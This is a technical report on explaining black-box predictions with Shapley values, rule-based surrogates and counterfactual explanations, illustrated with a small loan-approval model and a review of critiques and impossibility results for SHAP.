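# Rules, Counterfactuals and Shapley Values as Explanations of Black-Box Predictions

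## Three ways to explain one prediction

A predictive model takes a description of a case and returns an output. For example, a bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return a decision to lend or refuse. Each input variable is called a *feature*. Most models learn the link between features and output from past data, and what they learn can involve millions of interacting numbers. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) still look for ways to give people reasons for the outputs.

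A *black-box model* is a predictive model whose workings the user cannot follow. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the function may be too complicated for any human to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. A black-box model may be no more accurate than one the user can follow. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool, to estimate whether someone will be rearrested after release. It needs more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well.

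The firms that use a model may not understand it either. British regulators surveyed financial firms for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that the firms consider most important, and only 24% of firms say they understand these third-party systems deeply, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The figures are rough because about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire and they assessed themselves.

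### Explaining after the fact

One way to deal with opacity is to build a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. The alternative is *post-hoc* explanation, which means applying a separate method to a trained model to explain what it does.

A post-hoc explanation is *local* if it covers one prediction and *global* if it covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, write the model as a function *b* that maps feature values *x* to an outcome *b*(*x*). Explaining the model means finding something readable that mimics *b* everywhere, while explaining an outcome means accounting for *b*(*x*) at a single *x*. An applicant who has been refused wants a local explanation, while a regulator looking for discrimination across thousands of applications will also want a global one.

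Methods also differ in the access they need. *Model-specific* methods use the internals, for instance the branches of a decision tree. *Model-agnostic* methods need only inputs and outputs. Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, describes the usual routine: sample some data, alter it, collect the model's outputs for the altered data, and aggregate the results. Anyone who can query the model can do this, even if the owner keeps the code secret. The price is usually speed, since methods that exploit the internals tend to run faster, according to the documentation of Alibi, a software library of explanation methods. (Confusingly, the same documentation uses "black-box method" to mean a model-agnostic one. The phrase there describes what the method needs, and implies nothing about whether a human could follow the model.)

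This report covers three forms of explanation. A *feature attribution* assigns each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. The best-known attributions are *Shapley values*, which average a feature's marginal contribution over all orders of revealing the features. A *rule-based surrogate* is an if-then rule, or a list or tree of such rules, fitted to imitate the model either on all inputs or near one case. A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input, usually the smallest one, that would have given a different output. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also lists other forms, such as explanations by example and by concept. By 2021, Shapley values had become the de facto standard in many applications, which *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) attributes largely to their attractive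 mathematical properties.

Rudin thinks it is a mistake to explain black-box models for high-stakes decisions instead of using models that people can understand directly. An explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

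This is a good objection to surrogates, but it has less force against counterfactuals. A counterfactual reports the model's own output for one altered input rather than imitating the model, and anyone with access can check it by submitting that input. Molnar similarly judges counterfactuals very useful for justifying single predictions because they faithfully reflect the model's raw outputs, but treats attributions as a kind of further model on top of the first, and so perhaps less suitable when the stakes are high. Rudin would prefer to call many so-called explanations "summary statistics" of predictions, and the name seems apt for attributions, which average over many outputs. Such an average can be correct and still mislead someone who takes it for something else.

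### Why this rather than that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. A central finding is that explanations are *contrastive*, meaning that people who ask for an explanation want to know why an event P happened rather than another event Q. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling P the *fact* and Q the *foil*.

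People often leave the foil unstated, and an answer that works for one foil can fail for another. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

Contrast also makes short answers possible. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event; they pick out one or two causes. To explain why a program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", we only need to say that the animal has eight legs rather than six, without mentioning its eyes or wings.

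Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions have no foil. These questions, typically asked out of curiosity, call for an unbroken causal chain leading up to the fact. A refused loan applicant is unlikely to be asking that kind of question. Watson and colleagues observe that an applicant is probably less interested in why a credit score is exactly what it is than in why it fell below some threshold, say 700.

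Explanations of models also have foils, the alternatives with which they contrast the actual output, and the foil differs among the three forms. A counterfactual states its foil explicitly, such as approval instead of refusal. Shapley values compare the output with the average output over a *reference distribution*, the population from which the method draws values for features that it does not hold fixed. They therefore explain why the model gave this output rather than the average one for that population, and the explanation can change with the population. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that researchers should report them along with the scores. A rule gives the reader the least help in identifying the foil, because it lists conditions under which the output stays the same and leaves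 the reader to work out what would change it.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed three aims for explaining an automated decision to the person it affects. The explanation should help that person understand why the decision was made, provide grounds to contest it, and show what could change to get a better result in future. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

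That sentence serves the third aim well. It is less useful to someone who wants to contest the refusal, because the real problem might be a default that the lender recorded by mistake, which a sentence about income would not reveal. Wachter and colleagues concede that a single counterfactual may point to data that are correct and that the applicant cannot change, even when other data could have been corrected, so they recommend offering several. They also warn anyone looking for discrimination that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision.

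### A loan model small enough to check

Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not), or has both a high income and a clean credit record. Otherwise it refuses the loan. Each of the three features is either present or absent, so there are eight possible profiles. Our applicant has none of the three, so the model refuses the loan.

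| Guarantor | High income | Clean record | Decision | Share of population A | Share of population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refused (our applicant) | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| no | no | yes | refused | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| no | yes | no | refused | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| no | yes | yes | approved | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| yes | no | no | approved | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| yes | no | yes | approved | 12.5% | 2.5% |
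| yes | yes | no | approved | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| yes | yes | yes | approved | 12.5% | 2.5% |

The last two columns describe two reference populations. In population A each feature is present in half of applicants, independently of the others, so all eight profiles are equally common. Population B is the same except that only 10% of applicants have a guarantor. The model approves 62.5% of applicants in A and 32.5% in B. It is a useful example because readers can understand it without special methods and check any explanation of it against the table.

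Here is what the applicant might receive, in plain words.

- A feature attribution, with population A as the reference: "All three missing features counted against you. The missing guarantor counted by far the most, and your income and your record counted much less, by equal amounts."
- A feature attribution, with population B as the reference: "All three missing features counted against you. Your income and your record counted equally, and each counted more than the missing guarantor."
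- A rule: "The model refuses everyone who has neither a guarantor nor a high income."
- A counterfactual: "If you had had a guarantor, you would have got the loan."

All three explanations are true of the model, but the counterfactual uses one feature, the rule two and the attributions three. The rule could equally have paired the missing guarantor with the credit record, since the table gives no reason to prefer income. Another possible counterfactual is a high income together with a clean record, but that requires two changes, while adding a guarantor requires only one.

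The attribution for population B ranks the guarantor last, although having a guarantor is the only single change that would have reversed the refusal. High income ranks joint first, although the applicant would still have been refused with a high income alone. The comparison group is the only difference between A and B, since the model and the applicant are the same in both.

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría and colleagues (2020) made a similar argument against importance scores in general. They showed that a feature with a large score for a prediction may not affect the corresponding decision, and that the scores do not indicate whether or how features influence decisions. Attribution methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. When Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks in 2022, the median rank correlation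 between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey have since traced many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including the reference.

Our four explanations differ without contradicting each other, because each is the answer to a different question about the same refusal. The visual tool in *XALIGN* (2026) displays rules and attributions for the same model together, so that users can find contradictions and resolve them with their knowledge of the domain. That may well help when a rule imitates the model poorly or the data are bad, but here there is no contradiction to resolve with knowledge of banking.

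### The model and the applicant's life

An applicant who reads "because you have no guarantor" has learned something about the model, but could easily mistake it for something about the world. The model is a function, and the table contains everything relevant to what caused its output. Explaining what causes what in the applicant's life would require information about jobs, debts and relatives who might be willing to sign, which the table doesn't contain. The Alibi documentation makes this distinction for plots of how a model's average output varies with a feature, describing the relationship as "causal for the model, but not necessarily for the real world".

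Changing this applicant's income in the table from low to high, with everything else left the same, still gives a refusal. But an actual pay rise might let the applicant clear some arrears, and after a few years the credit record might be clean too. The pay rise would then have led to an approval through its effects on arrears and the credit record.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such connections and treat the features as independent. They defend this partly on the ground that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. The defence is convincing for that purpose, because a clerk who types in the wrong income does not thereby change the credit record. They also argue that an accurate causal model of how a person's circumstances depend on one another is extremely hard to build and even harder to explain to a lay audience. That is surely right, but it does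 not make the independence assumption any safer for advice about the future, where changing one feature may well change others.

People can also make the opposite mistake and take a correlation in the world for a fact about the model. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could reproduce the model's outputs fairly accurately with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake about COMPAS when it fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. In our loan example, if nearly everyone with a guarantor also owned a home, a rule about home ownership might imitate the model very well, but an applicant who believed it and bought a house would still be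 refused.

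## What a Shapley value says about a prediction

The attributions in the loan example come from a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did so in 2010, and Lundberg and Lee popularised the idea in 2017 with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a method and software tool. Shapley values are still a default choice for feature attribution, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

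### Formula, axioms and payoff

The formula needs a *payoff function* *v*, which gives a number *v*(*S*) for every set *S* of features. For a model with *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over all sets *S* of features that do not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The right-hand bracket is the *marginal contribution* of *i* to *S*, which is the payoff with *i* added minus the payoff without it. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore what we get if we reveal the features one at a time, note how much the payoff changes when *i* appears, and average that change over every possible order.

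The usual argument for the formula is that no other one satisfies these four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of all the features together, minus the payoff of none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the payoff gets zero.
- Additivity: if a payoff function is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values under those two.

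Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Without additivity, we could give dummy features nothing and split the total equally among all the other features, however much their contributions differ.

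The axioms do not specify the payoff. In SHAP, *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when the features in *S* are fixed at their values in the case being explained and the rest vary over the reference distribution. It equals the average output when *S* is empty and the prediction when *S* contains every feature. Shapley values with this payoff are called *SHAP scores*, and by efficiency they add up to the prediction minus the average output.

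In the loan example, approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. The table gives the payoff of every set of features for our applicant.

| What we know the applicant lacks | Expected output, population A | Expected output, population B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.625 | 0.325 |
| guarantor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| high income | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| clean record | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| guarantor, high income | 0 | 0 |
| guarantor, clean record | 0 | 0 |
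| high income, clean record | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

Three features can be revealed in six orders. In population A, the missing guarantor comes first in two of them and lowers the expected output from 0.625 to 0.25, a change of −3/8. In the other four, it lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, a change of −1/2. Its average over the six orders is −11/24, or about −0.458. Income changes the output in only three orders, by −1/8 in the two where it comes first and by −1/4 in the one where it comes second, after the guarantor. Averaged over all six orders, its score is −1/12, and the record has the same score. The three scores sum to −5/8, the change from the average output of 0.625 to 0, a refusal.

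The same calculation for population B gives about −0.092 for the guarantor and −0.117 each for income and record. The guarantor comes last because nine in ten applicants in B have none, so learning that our applicant has none hardly lowers the expected prediction. If we vary only the share of applicants with guarantors, the ranking flips at one in eight.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

The features in populations A and B are independent, so it is clear how to let the unknown ones vary. When features are correlated, there are two ways to do this. The *marginal* (or "interventional") version draws the unknown features from the whole population, whatever the known values are. The *conditional* version draws them only from cases that share the known values. According to Sarpong and Commey, marginal scores describe how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to a baseline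 value, while conditional scores describe how the expected prediction changes when we observe the feature.

Suppose we add home ownership to the loan data. The model doesn't use it, but in population A the applicants who own a home are exactly those who have a guarantor. Our applicant has neither. The marginal version gives home ownership a score of zero and leaves the other scores unchanged. In the conditional version, knowing that the applicant doesn't own a home tells us that there is no guarantor, so the two features each get a score of −7/32 (about −0.219). The scores for income and record become −3/32 each. An applicant who read the conditional scores would think that owning a home mattered as much as having a guarantor, although it has no effect on the decision.

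Some people want this behaviour because conditional scores can expose a link between the output and a feature that the model never uses. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Adler and colleagues on auditing models for proxies, such as a lender's use of neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the conditional version confuses association with causation, and recommended the marginal one for almost all purposes. I think they are right if the question is what made the model refuse, but an auditor looking for proxies has a different question.

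But the marginal version also has a drawback. Computing it requires running the model on applicants who have a guarantor and no home, and the population contains no such people. Our loan model has a definite output for them, but a trained model has never seen such a case, so its output may be arbitrary, and the scores still depend on it. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the other two. Drawing the third at random produces inputs that almost never satisfy that equation. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed how to exploit this weakness. They built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that SHAP's approximation relies on, and the resulting explanations looked fair.

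The conditional version avoids such inputs, but it requires a separate distribution for every set of known features. Twenty features make more than a million sets. These distributions are typically unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so someone has to estimate them, and that means modelling the data on top of the model that needs explaining. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* adds that two packages which estimate conditional importances, shapr and xplainfi, attach no confidence intervals with established guarantees. (There are further versions. *Causal Shapley values*, for instance, keep the axioms but use a payoff that *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines in terms of interventions.)

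Researchers disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, but according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most common software packages use the marginal one. Kumar and colleagues note that when Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they defined the scores with conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP, their algorithm for any type of model, estimates marginal ones. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP" alone which version a chart shows.

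### What the scores are good for

SHAP gives every feature a score in the units of the model's output, and the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If a lender's model predicts a default risk of 30% where the average is 10%, the scores add up to 20 percentage points. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know why a case is unusual compared with a sensible reference population.

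Calculating Shapley values exactly can be slow because it involves every set of features, so software usually approximates them. Decision trees, and the large collections of trees in random forests and gradient boosting, are an exception. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, estimates conditional expectations without sampling, from the proportion of matching training cases that end up in each leaf of a tree. It would give our applicant's home ownership no credit, though, because the trees hold no information about features they don't use.

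Analysts also combine scores for single predictions into global summaries. They average each feature's absolute scores over many cases and often discard the features with small averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this is unsafe, at least with marginal scores. They constructed a function of two features whose data lie on a ring. The function depends on the first feature, but that feature's score is zero at every point of the ring. Marginal scores also depend on the function's values off the ring, which the researchers chose so that the first feature's contributions cancelled.

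They also proved that a small change to common practice makes the summaries usable. The change is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that every combination of feature values becomes possible. Surprisingly, this works by including more of the unrealistic inputs that caused the problem. If a feature's average absolute score is still small after shuffling, dropping the feature has little effect. The result holds for KernelSHAP too, however badly it approximates the exact scores.

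### Four objections from Kumar and colleagues

Kumar and colleagues agree that the mathematics is sound but deny that it suits the purposes people want explanations for. They object, among other things, that the foil, the average output, may not be the output of any actual case. In population A, for example, the average is 62.5% of an approval, which no applicant receives. This seems to me the mildest of the objections, since a lender can choose a more useful reference, such as applicants it has approved. Merrick and Taly proposed contrasting a case with selected reference cases in this way.

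Even then, Kumar and colleagues reply, a score doesn't correspond to any particular change. It is an average of marginal contributions, only one of which is the effect of changing that feature alone. For example, a high income alone would not have reversed the refusal, and income contributes nothing in any order that reveals the record before it. Its whole score of −1/12 comes from the other orders, in which we pretend not to know the record yet.

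Another objection is that conditional SHAP scores can change when a feature is duplicated. Suppose one model uses features A, B and C, where C always equals B, and a second takes only A and B but feeds B in twice. The two models give the same output for every real case. In the three-feature model, A's score is one third of its contribution when it comes first plus two thirds of its contribution when B is already known. In the two-feature model, both weights are one half. We saw such a change when merely listing home ownership as a feature moved the income score from −1/12 to −3/32. That shift is small, but if B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking copy of it, two fairness audits of what is effectively one model could produce different numbers. Frye and colleagues suggested counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects, which helps if we know what causes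 what.

The third objection is that the scores suit additive models but not multiplicative ones. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, which is what most people would expect. But if a model multiplies its features, all independent with mean zero, the expected output is zero until the last feature is known, so every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With two features at 100 and 0.01, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5.

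The equal split is fair in one sense, because replacing either number with its mean of zero would make the product zero. But it is useless for judging small changes. Adding 1 to the feature at 100 raises the output by 0.01, while adding 1 to the feature at 0.01 raises it by 100.

A single feature is enough to illustrate the last objection. Let *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², and let *x* follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. Someone with *x* = 1 gets an output of 2, so the SHAP score of *x* is +2. This output is the maximum, and raising *x* to 2 would lower it to 1. The person might well take the positive score to mean that a higher *x* would be better still, but the score, though correct as a comparison with the average, contains no information about which way to change *x*.

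### A deciding feature with a score of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that SHAP scores can be misleading about which features matter at all. One of their examples is a regression tree with two features, each 0 or 1, and four equally likely inputs.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
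| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the case to explain) |

When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. Yet the SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2.

The average output is 0.75. If we reveal feature 1 first, the expected output rises to 1, so feature 1 contributes +0.25. If we reveal feature 2 first, the expected output rises to 1.25, and revealing feature 1 then lowers it to 1, so feature 1 contributes −0.25. Feature 1's two contributions average to 0. Feature 2 contributes +0.5 when revealed first and nothing when revealed second, which averages to 0.25.

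These scores satisfy all the axioms. Feature 2 isn't a dummy, because it changes the output whenever feature 1 is 0, and the scores add up to the gap from the average. Feature 1 doesn't score zero everywhere either, since it scores 0.5 for the input where feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0. But someone who wanted to know what determined this output would look at the wrong feature. The error can be as large as we like. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) write the outputs in the first two rows as 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, which gives scores of 0 and α. The tree above has α = 1/4. Raising α changes only the outputs where feature 1 is 0, yet it increases feature 2's score in a case where feature 1 is 1.

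The argument began with classifiers in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which counts a feature as *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output. The paper proves that, for Boolean functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges that the earlier classifiers could be criticized as hand-picked, and responds with unlimited families of regression models, some of them smooth. The problem is therefore not confined to a few odd examples, but these results don't show how often it occurs in models trained on real data.

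A better defence of SHAP is that its scores and relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this defence, arguing that a score of zero for a crucial feature will mislead decision-makers whatever meaning we assign to it. I would make a weaker claim. The zero correctly measures how far feature 1 moved the output from the average, when we average over the orders in which features can be added. But Štrumbelj and Kononenko, when they introduced these scores, took a zero to mean that a feature had no influence, and many users still hold this interpretation, which the critics have refuted.

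Some SHAP users defend it by its record instead. Létoffé and colleagues quote recent work that acknowledges the limitations but points to discoveries in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. That is true, but the discoveries, if they hold up, would be some evidence that the scores often give useful guidance. The criticism has also had an effect outside explainable AI. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining the answers to database queries, accepts that the criticism casts doubt on SHAP's theoretical guarantees.

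### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the payoff, so they change it and keep Shapley's formula. In their corrected version, *v*(*S*) is 1 if the values of the features in *S* guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only in orders where adding it completes the guarantee. In the regression tree, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

For our loan applicant, the refusal becomes certain once we know that there is no guarantor and that either the income or the record is lacking. Of the six orders in which we could learn these three facts, the missing guarantor is the one that makes the refusal certain in four, and income and record in one each, so their scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The scores are the same in populations A and B, because whether the refusal is certain does not depend on how common any feature value is. This is an advantage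 when the explanation is for someone who is not a statistician.

The correction also loses information. The corrected scores have no sign, and they add up to 1 for every prediction, so they don't show how far an output lies from normal. They also depend only on whether each set of features guarantees the output. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, point out that two sets may both fail to do so although one comes much closer. Their finer payoff counts how many of the nearest counterexamples a set rules out, and for decision trees they can compute the resulting scores in polynomial time.

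For complex models, checking a guarantee against every possible input takes too long, so the group's tool, nuSHAP, checks it only against a sample of cases, such as the training data. It then estimates the scores from random orders of the features, with a known bound on the sampling error. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. A set of features may appear to guarantee the output only because the sample contains no exception.

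Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP tool on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They explained 50 predictions for each tabular dataset and 20 for MNIST, giving both tools the same samples. They then measured how well the two rankings of the top five features agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Mean agreement was 0.84 on the iris data, which has four features, and about 0.7 on another small dataset. It was 0.37 or less on the adult census dataset, below 0.1 on a dataset with 85 features, and 0.0 on MNIST. Running times were comparable, though SHAP was quicker on the smallest datasets and nuSHAP was quicker on MNIST, taking 49 seconds to SHAP's 281.

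They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too strong for the small datasets, where the rankings often agreed. An MNIST image also has 784 pixels, so two reasonable methods could easily choose different top fives from among neighbouring pixels. More importantly, the experiment measures disagreement, which can show that SHAP is wrong only to someone who already accepts that importance should track guarantees. Even so, the low agreement on larger tables means that the choice of payoff makes a big practical difference, and that the regression tree is not just a curiosity.

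### An impossibility theorem

The objections so far rest on particular models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about what users can infer from a score in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Suppose a user has one feature's attribution for a case *x* and wants to know which of two behaviours the model would show, such as its output rising or falling, if that feature moved within a small distance δ of its present value.

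The theorem covers every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the scores sum to the output minus its average over the reference distribution. Linear means that, if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would have had in its own function alone. SHAP satisfies both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. Two assumptions do the rest:

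- The feature is continuous, with possible values on both sides of the small interval around *x*, and the reference distribution puts some probability on values outside that interval.
- The class of models is rich enough. It must contain every model that follows either candidate behaviour inside the interval and is made up of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

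Under these assumptions, no test that uses only the attribution can tell the two behaviours apart better than random guessing. The test's lowest success rate among models with one behaviour and its lowest among models with the other add up to at most 1, the total a user would get by tossing a coin.

The proof constructs, for any behaviour near *x* and any number, a model in the class that has that behaviour and receives that number as its score. Completeness makes the score depend on the average output, which in turn depends on what the model does far from *x*. By adjusting the model there, we can give a rising model and a falling model the same score. Kumar and colleagues' function 2 − (*x* − 1)² was one case where the score gave no direction, and the theorem shows that the problem is general.

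The theorem about random guessing covers the worst case over a rich class of models, so it does not imply that SHAP scores are noise in every application. It doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour the scores recover exactly, or to our loan model with its three yes-or-no features. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a result beyond the worst case. For simple curves of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, they showed that under a suitable reference distribution the sign of the score at *x* = 1 gives the wrong direction for the slope at least a quarter of the time.

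They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether explanation methods could identify whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near *x*, such as taking its gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method worked well on images. These results date from 2022 and come from small networks, but they suggest that the problem the theorem describes is not limited to contrived cases.

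Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study whose researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. The theorem means that such an inference needs support beyond the Shapley values, such as knowledge that the model is simple.

One alternative is to test the model's sensitivity directly by querying it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. Another is to keep the scores and report more information with them. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever provides a SHAP explanation should also report how stable the scores are for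 similar cases and state which conclusions the reader may draw. They add that this information can tie the scores to the prediction only if features do not interact strongly. Our loan model would already be a difficult case because it requires a high income and a clean record together.

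## Rules that imitate the model

A rule can directly state an interaction between features: "Without a guarantor, the model approves only applicants who have both a high income and a clean record." Few models come with such rules, so researchers query the model and fit a rule-based surrogate to its predictions.

### Fitting a tree to the model's answers

Early methods for extracting rules from neural networks searched through possible rules for those that matched the network's behavior. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) treated rule extraction as a learning problem instead. A learning algorithm is normally limited to the examples in its training set, but when it is learning to imitate another model, it can also generate new inputs and run that model to get the outputs.

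In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which grows a decision tree in this way. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, or *splits*, until each case reaches a *leaf* that holds an output. TREPAN works as follows:

1. Replace the outcomes in the training data with the network's own outputs, and start with a tree that has a single leaf.
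2. Find the leaf where a split could help most. A leaf's priority is the share of cases that reach it, times the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. Collect at least 1,000 cases that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf. If the training data contain too few, make up more and let the network label them.
4. Split the leaf with the question that best separates the network's outputs.
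5. Repeat until every leaf almost certainly contains a single output, or until the tree reaches a size limit.

Ordinary tree algorithms choose their lowest splits from the few examples that reach them, so they often choose badly. TREPAN can generate as many examples as it needs. It also allows *m-of-n* splits, which test whether at least *m* out of *n* conditions hold.

In the loan example with population A, a single leaf that approves everyone disagrees with the model on 37.5% of applicants. After a split on the guarantor, the only errors are for the 12.5% of applicants who have no guarantor but have a high income and a clean record. An ordinary tree needs two more splits to correct these errors, one on income and one on the record, and the first removes no errors by itself. TREPAN needs only one more split, "at least two of: high income, clean record".

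*Fidelity* is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model, so the tree with one split on the guarantor has a fidelity of 87.5%. In their survey, Guidotti and colleagues explain that researchers measure fidelity as they measure accuracy, but with the model's outputs in place of the true outcomes. A surrogate can therefore have high fidelity to a model that is often wrong.

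Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets. They limited each tree to 15 splits because a very faithful tree may have to be very large. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a set of gene sequences to 95.9% on voting records from the US Congress. The trees also predicted the true outcomes better than trees that standard algorithms learned directly from the data, though the difference on the gene sequences was not statistically significant. On heart-disease data, for example, the TREPAN tree was 81.8% accurate, compared with 71.0% for the standard algorithm C4.5 and 84.5% for the network.

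A single fidelity figure doesn't show where the errors fall. The guarantor tree agrees with the model on seven of the eight profiles and is always wrong about the eighth, people without a guarantor who earn well and have a clean record. The tree doesn't use income or record, so it can't show why the model approves these people. Fidelity also depends on the population. In population B, the same tree has a fidelity of 77.5%, while the rule "refuse everyone", which explains nothing, reaches 67.5%.

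Researchers still build global surrogates in much the same way. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), a neural network labels a dataset, and an ordinary decision tree at most three questions deep learns from those labels. In a newer step, users can query the tree for contrastive rules, which lead to a different output, and the tool measures the fidelity of those rules to the original network. This check is useful because a rule from the tree may predict an approval where the network still predicts a refusal.

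### Rule sets with a price on length

Unlike the rules in a decision tree, the rules in a *rule set* don't all have to begin with the same question, but someone must decide how many rules to include and what to do when they overlap. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017) made these choices explicit in a method called BETA. Its rules have two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as patients over 50, and inner rules describe what the model predicts for that group.

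BETA looks for the rule set with the highest weighted sum of five terms. Two reward agreement with the model and the number of cases the rules cover. The other three penalise the number of conditions, overlap between rules, and the use of the same feature in both the outer and inner levels. BETA also sets fixed limits on the number of rules, the number of groups and the length of any condition. The user can set the weights, which determine how much fidelity to give up for a shorter explanation.

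Penalizing overlap can hide one of the reasons for a decision. In the loan example, two short rules cover all refusals of people without a guarantor: "low income, refuse" and "no clean record, refuse". Our applicant satisfies both, which counts as ambiguity. Changing the second rule to "high income but no clean record, refuse" removes the overlap, but our applicant then falls under only the income rule and no longer learns that the record was also a problem.

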